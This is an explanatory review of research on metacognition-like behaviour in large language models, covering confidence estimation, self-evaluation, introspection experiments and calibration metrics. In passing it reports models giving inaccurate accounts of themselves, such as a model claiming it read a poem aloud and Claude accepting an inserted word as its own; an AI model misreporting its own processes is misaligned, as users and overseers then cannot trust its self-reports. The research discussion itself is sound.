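# Metacognition-like behaviours in large language models: self-evaluation, confidence estimation and adaptive reasoning

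## Metacognition in people and the three behaviours in language models

Metacognition is the capacity of a system to assess and regulate its own thinking. The American psychologist John Flavell named it in the 1970s, and psychologists have since studied it mainly in people who are learning, remembering or deciding. People use it when they reread a paragraph they did not understand, or when they don't buzz in a quiz because they are unsure of the answer. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied the word to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models evaluate their own answers, estimate their confidence in them, and vary how much reasoning they use on a problem. A cautious name for these behaviours is "functional analogues of metacognition". It means that they serve some of the same functions as metacognition in people,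 but does not imply that the mechanism, or any experience, is the same.

Much of this research borrows its framework from two psychologists of memory, Nelson and Narens. Their 1990 paper *Metamemory* divided thinking into an object level, which does the remembering or calculating, and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring carries information up from the object level, such as how likely an answer is to be right. Control acts in the other direction, with the meta-level using its assessment to start, continue or stop a process at the object level. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Control by itself brings back no information, so the meta-level also needs monitoring.

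Their recurring example is a student preparing for an exam. The student decides how well to learn each item, allowing for some forgetting before the exam. Monitoring is the student's judgement, after some study, of whether they would recall the item in the exam. Control is what the student does next. If the judgement falls short of the goal, the student keeps studying the item, perhaps with a different method, and otherwise moves to the next one. This process can fail badly. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told people to study each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly, but those people recalled 49% on the test. They may have misjudged their memories, or they may have stopped before they were really sure. Researchers cannot distinguish poor monitoring from poor control by a test score alone, and they face the same difficulty with language models.

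Answering a question involves the loop too. A quick feeling of knowing helps a person decide whether to search memory. The search continues while that feeling stays strong enough and the person is willing to keep going, and the person gives an answer only if their confidence in it passes some threshold. The threshold can change even when memory does not. Nelson and Narens report that high altitude on Mount Everest made people give fewer wrong answers without changing how often they recalled the right one. People can also have a feeling of knowing about a wrong answer, as when some people retrieve Sydney as the capital of Australia.

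### How a model produces an answer

The same question can be put to a language model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In doing so it produces activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "The capital of Australia is" a small model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 and "Sydney" 0.25. Sampling then draws one token according to these probabilities, so about one run in four produces "Sydney". The program adds the chosen token to the text and the model computes again, repeating the process to produce longer answers. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a set of teaching slides, illustrates this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, where "Darwin" is the most probable next token once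 the answer so far is "Charles".

Before answering, many recent models write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The trace becomes part of the model's input, which is enough for the extra writing to help. For example, if a model asked for the capital of Australia writes that Sydney is the largest city but parliament sits in Canberra, the probability of "Sydney" as the final answer should fall.

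These probabilities come from training. Developers first train the network on a vast body of text until it predicts the next token well. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual methods: fine-tuning on example responses, tuning towards responses that people or other models prefer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards results that a program can check, such as code that compiles. Any of these can change how a model expresses its certainty. People tend to prefer answers without hedges, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) suggests that tuning on those preferences may be one reason models seldom express doubt.

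### One question, three behaviours

If the model answers "Sydney" after spreading its probability over two cities, it has not yet shown metacognition, because that spread is part of the object-level work of producing a word. The spread becomes material for monitoring when a further process uses it.

A user now asks how sure the model is, and it writes "80%". This is confidence estimation, which means producing a value or phrase for how likely an answer is to be correct. A researcher can also get such a value by reading the 0.25 probability that the model assigned to "Sydney", asking the question a hundred times and counting how often each city comes up, or training a small classifier on the model's activations. Steyvers and Peters report that estimates from token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Stated confidence counts as monitoring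 to the extent that it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. A model that writes "80%" after every answer is therefore not monitoring, even if it is right 80% of the time. It would be control if low confidence changed what the model did, such as making it withhold the answer.

It is less clear whether the token probabilities themselves are evidence of metacognition. Steyvers and Peters treat them as implicit indicators and compare them with experiments in which rats waited longer for a food reward when they were surer of a choice. The comparison is too generous to the model, because a rat that waits is acting on its uncertainty, whereas the researcher looks up the model's probabilities and the model itself may never use them.

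Self-evaluation is a model's judgement of an answer it has produced. In a common version, introduced by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, the model first answers a question, and a separate prompt then asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to "true" as against "false", so this version also yields a confidence estimate. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a low score for "Sydney" and a high one for "Canberra" would be monitoring, and replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" would be control. However, the model takes in its earlier answer as text, much as it would take in an answer someone else had typed. Success may therefore show only that the model has information about Australia, and finding out whether it has any information about itself takes a different kind of experiment.

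The third behaviour, adaptive reasoning, means changing the length, method or direction of reasoning in response to the problem or to progress on it. Monitoring here is whatever detects that the answer "Sydney" looks doubtful, and control is the longer trace, the new approach or the decision to stop. Some models write at length about everything, so a long trace is evidence of adaptive reasoning only if the extra work depends on the problem's difficulty or the model's progress.

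Abstaining is one way to stop, and machine-learning researchers have long studied the choice between answering and abstaining under the name selective prediction (*Agentic Self-Awareness*, 2026). What counts as abstaining depends on the definition. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses a second model as a judge, with instructions to accept "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a fault in the question. A reply that answers the question as written, without enough caveats, does not count. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers often optimise systems to answer, and the available controls tend to allow only full compliance or complete refusal.

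Monitoring and control can diverge in models, as they do in people. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 models forced-choice questions and, after each answer, asked whether to keep or withdraw it. It measured how much more often a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. The difference averaged 39 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept about 95% or more of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers across the five main tasks, although it scored 100% on four of them.

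Cacioli describes the models that kept nearly everything as consistent with monitoring without control. They are equally consistent with no monitoring at all, because a choice that never varies cannot show whether any monitoring took place. It helps to test monitoring and control separately. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) collected confidence ratings from GPT-5 and two other models in one set of experiments. In another, they left confidence out and told the models that one of two answers carried a high risk if wrong. All three models shifted their choices in line with the stated risk. That is a form of control, but a general lean away from the risky answer would not by itself show that the models knew which of their judgements were unreliable.

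### Learned in training, with no module for it

In a standard language model, the same network, with the same learned settings, produces the answer "Sydney", the figure of 80% and the verdict on whether the answer is true. The model has no separate meta-level built to monitor the rest. Steyvers and Peters explain that psychologists usually think people's confidence rests on a second-order representation, an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Steyvers and Peters suspect that language models may not form such a representation unless the design includes it or a prompt calls for it.

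Whatever does the monitoring in an ordinary model must have arisen in training, and there is some direct evidence of this. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten models on factual multiple-choice questions. Their stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy at first, but fine-tuning substantially strengthened the relation in every model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied concept injection, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a running model and ask whether the model detects it. The circuit involved in detection was absent from the base model, the version before post-training, and appears to develop during post-training. This ability is narrow and may have little to do with judging whether a factual answer is correct, but the result shows that training can produce machinery for reporting on internal states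 where none was designed.

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), records the sceptical view that apparent metacognition is a by-product of copying complex patterns in the training data. People often write "wait, let me check that", so a model trained to predict text will learn to write it too. This accounts for the phrase, but the model's use of it could still be linked to actual errors. If a model writes "let me check" mostly when its answer is wrong, and the check mostly corrects the answer, then it has learned more than a manner of speaking. Only measurements can show whether a model does this.

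Engineers can also place the monitor outside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues mention search agents (models that look things up over many steps) with separate monitors that detect when the reasoning no longer agrees with the retrieved material and trigger a correction. If this counts as metacognition, it belongs to the whole system.

### A word with many uses

Machine-learning papers use "metacognition" for much more than the loop of monitoring and control. Liu and colleagues find no clear definition and no consensus. One group in their survey reserves "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Another uses "meta-reasoning" for instructing a model to evaluate a solution, find the faulty step and explain it. A stricter proposal, called "meta-reflection", requires a model to maintain its performance by changing strategy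 when the task changes, in cases where keeping the old strategy would have hurt performance. The loosest uses cover almost any prompt that asks a model to reflect and revise. In "metacognitive prompting", researchers tell the model in a system prompt that it has good metacognition. This usefully makes its expressions of uncertainty match its internal uncertainty better, but it is quite different from the loop of monitoring and control.

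The word also refers to training methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses metacognitive signals to teach models to monitor and learn from their own performance. *Agentic Self-Awareness* starts from the same distinction between knowing and acting, but studies the judgement of whether the available information and environment warrant completing a task, regardless of the agent's own chance of success. Cacioli complains that the field borrows the vocabulary of cognitive science without the formal frameworks that made it precise. That seems right, and stricter definitions would help, but readers still have to interpret the existing papers as they are.

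Van Duijn and colleagues offer a practical remedy, which is to ask three questions about each finding: what exactly is monitored, how do we know, and does the result change what the model does next? For the model that was 80% sure of Sydney, the figure might track the chance that the answer is correct, or it might track output consistency, meaning how strongly the model's answers to one question concentrate on a single answer. A model that says "Sydney" on every run is perfectly consistent, whether or not that answer is correct.

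Assessments of a model's confidence depend on the evidence used, since a stated percentage, a token probability and a pattern of activations can indicate different levels of confidence in the same answer. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own thinking as readings from an imperfect telescope, and studied both their distortions and what they got right. The same approach applies to a model's statements about itself, but researchers can also examine the model's internal workings.

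A model may assign only 30% confidence to Sydney and still write it into the itinerary. Van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence for control to be weaker than the evidence for monitoring, because models often have some signal about the quality of their answers but fail to act on it.

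## What calling the behaviours "functional" claims

Suppose the model does act on its doubt. Halfway through the itinerary, it writes "wait, I'm not sure Sydney is the capital" and asks the user to check before booking anything. One could make four claims about this reply, each stronger than the one before.

The *resemblance claim* is only that the reply looks like something a doubtful person would write, so a transcript is enough to support it. The *regulation claim* is that an internal signal tracked how doubtful the model's answer was and caused the model to stop and ask. To support this, researchers have to show that the signal varies with the model's chance of being wrong, and that changing the signal changes the behaviour. The *second-order claim* is that the model represented its own answer or its own uncertainty, and not just Australian cities. The *experience claim* is that the model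 felt something, as a person does when a name is on the tip of their tongue.

Calling a behaviour "functional" means making the regulation claim. An analogue that performs part of metacognition's function needs a signal and something that uses the signal. The words "I'm not sure" perform none of that function if they aren't linked to the model's state. The term leaves the second-order and experience claims open, so a researcher can use it while believing either, both or neither. Liu and colleagues similarly write that metacognition does not necessarily require consciousness and can operate "functionally" in language models.

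Researchers can apply the label "functional" more widely than their evidence supports. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) use "functional metacognitive states" for six internal variables, including self-assessed capability, perceived risk and the expertise of the audience. They gave models the same question in two framings, for instance telling the model either that it was an experienced mathematician or that it was a small model that often makes mistakes. They then trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations which framing the model had received. The classifiers were almost always right in the two largest of the four models tested from Alibaba's Qwen family. Finally, the researchers added the direction a classifier had learned to a model's activations as it ran. In a smaller Qwen model, pushing towards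 "capable" raised accuracy on school maths problems from 25% to 44%. Pushing along the direction for audience expertise did almost nothing, although the classifiers could detect that state well, so Li and colleagues call such states "read-only".

A read-only state does not satisfy the regulation claim because nothing uses it. Self-assessed capability does affect behaviour, but despite the name, the assessment came from the prompt and not from the model. The experiment shows that the model registers the prompt's description of it and acts on that description, but not that this state tracks the model's actual capability.

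### Animals that decline a test

Psychologists had a similar argument about animals. In the 1990s J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a high tone and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial, and the dolphin used this mostly for tones close to the boundary, where it made the most mistakes. Monkeys behaved similarly when they judged visual patterns. The animals may have been responding to their own uncertainty, or they may have learned a rule about the stimuli, that sounds or patterns in the middle of the range are best skipped.

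Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment made that explanation harder to sustain because it tested memory. A rhesus monkey saw a picture and then waited. On some trials, before the test appeared, it could choose to take the test or decline it for a less attractive food reward. Nothing on the screen at that point showed how well the monkey remembered the picture. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that reviews this work, reports that after longer delays the monkeys matched less accurately and declined more tests. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that they were also right more often on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. That comparison matters because a monkey could learn to decline after any long wait without consulting its memory.

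In a later experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys bet on answers they had already given, and they chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images in sequence and asked which of two had come first. They were less accurate when the two images had appeared close together, and they avoided those tests more often.

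The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that such behaviour needs only first-order states, meaning states about the world. On this reading, a monkey with a faint memory of the picture expects less from the test, so the certain but poorer reward attracts it more. The faintness changes the choice directly, so the monkey need not represent its memory as faint. The philosopher Joëlle Proust instead proposed *procedural metacognition*, a capacity to evaluate one's own cognitive activity through feelings, such as uncertainty, that arise from how the activity is going. An animal can use these feelings to decide what to do without any concept of a memory or a belief.

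Carruthers's argument is compatible with the regulation claim. A faint memory that makes a monkey decline a test is an internal state that regulates behaviour, but Carruthers does not call this metacognition because for him metacognition requires the monkey to represent a mental state. The same applies to a model that asks the user for help because its probability is spread over two cities. Proust's account gives a reason to use the word even without such representation. Its idea of regulation without concepts carries over to models, but its appeal to feelings does so only if one also defends the experience claim. Even for animals, *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the link between metacognition and consciousness as a matter of active controversy.

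### A model that guesses its own temperature

Much of the dispute about language models concerns introspection, which is the capacity to discern one's own mental states and overlaps with monitoring. Philosophers have traditionally held that introspection is immediate and gives a person better access to their own mind than anyone else has. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, drop both requirements. Under their "lightweight" definition, a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition fits one family of theories about people, which holds that we work out our own mental states much as we work out those of others.

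Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the probabilities were 0.70 for Canberra, 0.25 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne (invented figures), a temperature of 0.5 would raise Canberra to about 0.88 and lower Sydney to 0.11. A temperature of 1.5 would lower Canberra to about 0.60 and raise Sydney to 0.30. The model has no direct access to the setting, and it cannot have memorised the value in training because users can change it from one request to the next.

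When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body heat. They then told it to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on whether its temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finish with one word. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The answer depended on the temperature, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the model reasoned from the sentence to its answer. They contrast this with a case in which a later Gemini model was asked to write a poem and explain how it wrote it. The model replied that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They judge that account to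 be mimicry of human writers.

The main strength of the lightweight definition is that every step in the chain can be inspected. The definition also extends naturally to confidence. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could answer a question several times in hidden reasoning, measure how much the answers agree, and report its uncertainty accordingly. Such a report would be useful to users regardless of how philosophers classify it.

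Other definitions put more weight on what the system does with the information. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) define introspection as representing one's own current mental states in a way that makes the information available for controlling one's behaviour at the time. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) requires accurate, decision-relevant beliefs about the model's own policy, meaning how it turns inputs into outputs. These definitions are closer to the regulation claim. In the elephant example, Gemini's judgement about its temperature did not change what it did next, so the example shows at most monitoring.

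Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person then reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but this is not introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

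Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. They count a process as introspection if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power could often extract the information by brute force. If a model could read off something that an outsider would need a computationally intensive analysis of its activations to find, that would count. Their motive is practical. Self-reports are attractive because they might let people bypass external evaluators, and a report that an evaluator could produce with no more computation does not help with that.

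They also tested the elephant example on four GPT and Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences and for other models' sentences. They were no more accurate about their own, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

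Chance accuracy is a problem for the lightweight view because its own definition requires reports to be accurate. Comșa and Shanahan offered the case as an illustration and left measurement to others, but on this evidence temperature was a poor example. The demand for privileged access, however, goes beyond the regulation claim. Someone who proofreads their own letter uses only what is on the page, and a colleague could do it equally well, but the writer has still checked and corrected their own work. A model that rereads its itinerary and replaces Sydney with Canberra has done the same, even if it has no privileged access and therefore no special authority about itself.

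### Representing a state as a state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept the demand for privileged access and also require second-order computation. Under this second condition, the report must come from internal states that represent something about the states used to do the task, for example that the answer was a guess.

Their argument starts from the premise that everything a language model does is a computation on activations. A model that labels a film review as negative is reading its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. Privileged access is not enough to make it introspection either. A model asked whether its answer to a question would begin with S might silently work out "Sydney" and check the first letter. An outsider could not get this from the prompt, so the access is privileged, but the model has only answered the question and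 looked at the answer.

Singh and colleagues explain the missing ingredient with a comparison from programming. Most programs compute with their stored values. A reflective program can also look up facts about those values and use those facts to choose what to do next. For example, an ordinary program might add up a list of prices, while a reflective one could also detect that one entry is text rather than a number and handle it differently. Language models certainly use their activations as an ordinary program uses its values. Singh and colleagues ask whether the models also represent their activations in the reflective sense.

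Accurate reports alone cannot show whether a model represents its own internal states. Suppose that the overall size of a model's activations increases when researchers tamper with them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size passes a threshold could then detect tampering reliably. An internal state directly causes the rule's output, but the rule contains nothing that represents tampering, or activations as activations, and it would print the same sentence if something harmless made the activations larger. Singh and colleagues compare such a detector to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes; saying that the strip "represents" temperature adds little to that description.

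They say better evidence would show that a state representing "my processing is abnormal" responds to many kinds of abnormality, and that other processes in the model use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Tests should also separate the state from its usual cue, larger activations, by tampering without enlarging them and by enlarging them without tampering. In their own experiments, models often reported tampering when only the prompt had changed.

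Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, makes a similar distinction but reaches a more favourable conclusion. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he claims that some Claude models have "functional introspective awareness", for which he sets four criteria. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, rather than through text the model has already written, which excludes the elephant sentence. Finally, the description must derive from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model internally represents the fact about itself before or while reporting it.

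Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with an example in which researchers stimulate the neurons that make a model say "love" and ask it what it is thinking about. The question might lead the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation might then make it say "love". The sentence would be true and caused by the stimulation, but the model would not have recognised the thought before saying the word. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought. The stimulation favours "love", not "yes", so a correct "yes" requires an additional step. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation and states that the experiments do not demonstrate it directly. The caution is justified because the threshold rule could also produce a "yes".

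Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, takes in the output of earlier layers and could in principle monitor them. The one-way flow of information through the layers therefore does little to settle whether a transformer could pass such a test, though some people think it rules this out. *Introspection in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes starting from that expectation and looking for possible mechanisms after seeing some positive results.

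If the threshold rule also halted the program, it would fully satisfy the functional claim about regulation without any second-order representation. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define their targets functionally, but object to the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests. When they conclude that the evidence for "metacognitive monitoring" is insufficient, they mean monitoring that includes second-order representation. Nelson and Narens's framework gives this usage some support, because its meta-level contains a model of the object level. A functional analogue performs some of the same functions but may lack such a model.

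Their argument about privileged access comes closer to the functional claim. If a model's confidence depends only on how obscure a question looks, it will often estimate its chance of error correctly, and to that extent it regulates itself. But it will go wrong where apparent obscurity is misleading. It will have low confidence in an obscure fact that it knows, and it won't check its answer to a familiar-looking question about the capital of Australia, even if that answer is wrong. Access to its own state would change its behaviour in these cases.

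### Heating systems and missing subjects

If a threshold rule can meet the regulation claim, many other things can too. The philosopher Daria Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, describes a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor every room, coordinate with one another and send readings to the owner's phone, while a built-in assistant picks the best temperature for the night. The system monitors, regulates and communicates, but it does not introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova replies that the mechanism could be the same if they were. If the thermostats' states happened to correlate closely with someone's moods, that person would count as introspecting under the liberal definition when they checked the display.

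Another philosopher, Daniel Stoljar, makes the point with a parody in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*. He defines "bistrospection" as any process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way it can use to control its behaviour. Someone who looks up nearby restaurants on a phone is bistrospecting, and so are aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a fuel store. Studying one case would not help anyone understand the other. Stoljar would limit introspection to a process by which a system represents its own conscious states, and which differs from the perception and inference we use on other people.

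These are good objections to a very liberal definition of introspection. They are weaker against the functional claim about metacognition, because metacognition concerns a system's own thinking and the thermostats monitor rooms. To the extent that the thermostat objection does apply, it shows that the regulation claim is easy to satisfy, not that it is false. That is a reason to be unimpressed by the bare claim and to ask what the signal tracks, how well, and what it controls. Stoljar's complaint that the cases have nothing in common applies to some of the looser uses of "metacognition" in machine learning, but less to research on confidence, where what is tracked is always the chance that an answer is right.

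Zakharova also argues that language models lack a subject that could introspect. Introspection takes time, so the subject who makes the judgement must be the same one who had the state. Zakharova draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that each step in a conversation with a chatbot is a separate processing event, and that different steps may run in different data centres. The program connects these steps by feeding a transcript back in at every turn. Even on Derek Parfit's undemanding view of personal identity, a lasting subject requires psychological connections of the right kind, such as memories and persisting intentions. Zakharova denies that a transcript can supply them.

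Comșa and Shanahan had anticipated part of this. Any model can continue another model's conversation as if it were its own, so they asked for the elephant sentence and the verdict within a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. Zakharova accepts that even a momentary subject might introspect, so she adds an argument that does not depend on how long the subject lasts. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but they cannot sensibly think "someone is hungry, but is it me?" Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence lacks this immunity, because the sentence might be another model's.

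That is right about the elephant sentence, but one of Lindsey's experiments complicates the general point. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked about it, and Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's answer therefore depended on more than the public text. But Claude was also claiming a word it had not produced, which is the kind of mistake that immunity would rule out.

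None of this refutes the regulation claim, and Zakharova does not suggest that it does. Zakharova holds that, without a subject, reliable reports about internal states amount to "functional self-monitoring, not genuine introspection". A researcher can accept that view while claiming only that a model's doubt about Sydney made it stop and ask.

A similar answer is available to someone who thinks that mental states require experience, so that a model without experience would have no thinking to monitor. Kammerer and Frankish consider this argument and suggest using "mental*" for states that work like mental states but involve no experience, and "introspection*" for the process that represents those states. The research can then continue as before. They doubt that experience, as philosophers usually conceive of it, is real, but one can accept their terms without sharing that doubt. The word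 "functional" in "functional metacognition" serves the same purpose as the asterisk, though readers may stop noticing it.

### Patterns from human text

The view that models merely reproduce patterns in human writing requires no theory of the self or consciousness. In Lindsey's words, the training data give models "a playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. *Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model with no introspective ability would still produce fluent descriptions of its inner life, because sentences such as "I am unable to form self-ascriptive attitudes" must be rare in the training data.

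The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, adds that nobody had to build self-reference into these models. Their ability to talk about themselves came from the same training that lets them talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics. A model could therefore discuss its own uncertainty as it would any other topic, without any special access to it.

This is a decisive objection to inferring regulation from resemblance. But how an ability was acquired does not determine what it does now. Children also learn to say "I'm not sure" by hearing others say it, and they come to use it when they are unsure.

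Concept injection can also test the imitation view, because it changes the model's internal state while keeping the prompt identical. If reports only continue patterns in text, the injection should not change them. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Training on human text explains why Claude had the vocabulary for such a report, but not why the report varied with the activations. It may well explain the details that Claude added, such as calling an injected thought "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that these may be embellishments.

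Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers do not have for most commercial models. For those models, *Introspection in LLMs* recommends borrowing from animal research and testing self-knowledge through arbitrary actions for which the model's training data offers no examples to copy. The results would still need careful analysis, since a model may be biased towards one action. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) argues for statistical measures that separate introspective capacity from such response biases and from first-order processes, and that researchers can apply to people, animals and machines.

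## Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

The regulation claim depends on a signal that varies with the model's chance of being wrong. To look for one, researchers give a model many questions with known answers, obtain a numerical confidence score for each of its answers, and compare the score with whether the answer is correct. Both the scoring and the comparison can be done in several ways, and a model can do well on one combination of methods and badly on another.

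### Four ways to get a confidence value

The cheapest is to read the model's token probabilities. When a question has options labelled A to D, one token is the whole answer, so its probability can serve directly as the confidence value. A longer answer has a probability for every token, and researchers often average the logarithms:

(1/L) × Σᵢ log pᵢ

Here L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. The average measures how predictable the wording was to the model, which depends only partly on the facts. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The model divides probability among these wordings, so it may give each one a modest value even when it is certain of the fact.

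The true-or-false question that Kadavath and colleagues introduced avoids much of this problem because the wording of the answer is already fixed. They first tested it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by pairing each multiple-choice question once with its correct option and once with a random wrong one. A model with 52 billion parameters was quite well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The model had not written any of these answers, so the result concerns its knowledge of the subjects. As van Duijn and colleagues report, Kadavath and colleagues also found that models judged their own answers rather well and could learn to predict whether they knew an answer before seeing the options.

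A researcher can also ask the same question many times and see how far the answers agree. The program groups the answers by meaning, often with the help of a second language model, and takes the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 100 runs produce "Canberra" 70 times, "Sydney" 25 times and "Melbourne" 5 times, the confidence in "Canberra" is 0.70. *Semantic entropy*, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues popularised in 2024, summarises the whole spread instead:

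H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers with meaning k. The entropy is 0 if every run gives the same answer. In the example it is about 1.08 bits, and it would fall to 0.88 if all 30 other runs had said "Sydney", although the share for "Canberra" would still be 0.70. The entropy and the share both measure how consistent the model's answers are, so neither can reveal a mistake that the model makes on every run.

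The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". Most recent studies use this method because it works with commercial models that do not reveal token probabilities. It is less clear what the stated confidence measures, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text. It could reflect anything from the model's actual uncertainty to the percentages that people usually write.

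### Calibration and sensitivity

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

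The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the average squared gap between confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σⱼ (cⱼ − aⱼ)²

Lower is better. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures sensitivity. It has a simple interpretation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

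AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right from wrong at all, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

Suppose three models each answer 70% of questions correctly. The first model's stated confidence is always 70%. The second's is 90% when its answer is right and 40% when it is wrong. The third's is 100% when its answer is right and 99% when it is wrong. Servajean and Servajean use this third pattern to show how far calibration and sensitivity can diverge.

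| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.19 | 0.055 | 1 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1 |

The model that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. ECE still ranks it first. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same criticism using a model that always says 90%. The Brier score does better because it also measures *resolution*, which is how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. It equals the calibration error (with squared gaps), minus the resolution, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the model that always says 70%, these three terms are 0, 0 and 0.21.

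Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, provided there is data to correct it with. A developer who discovered the last model's habit could read "99%" as "probably wrong" and reliably flag its errors. No such reinterpretation can help the model that always says 70%, because it gives every answer the same number. Poor calibration still misleads an ordinary user who takes "99%" at face value.

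### Correcting for ability

A high AUROC can mislead in comparisons between models or tasks. On an easy task, the evidence tends to be strong for right answers and weak for the rare wrong ones, so any sensible use of it will separate the two well. A hard task provides less evidence for telling them apart. A researcher who wants to compare monitoring ability alone has to account for this difference in evidence.

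Psychologists do so with *signal detection theory*, which describes a decision as a comparison between noisy evidence and a threshold. In one of the tasks that Servajean and Servajean used, a model decides whether a sentence came from a written or a spoken source. Take the proportion of written sentences that it calls written (the hit rate, H) and the proportion of spoken sentences that it wrongly calls written (the false-alarm rate, F). Its sensitivity on the task is

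d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with no lean towards either answer that gets about 77% of both kinds right has a d′ of 1.5.

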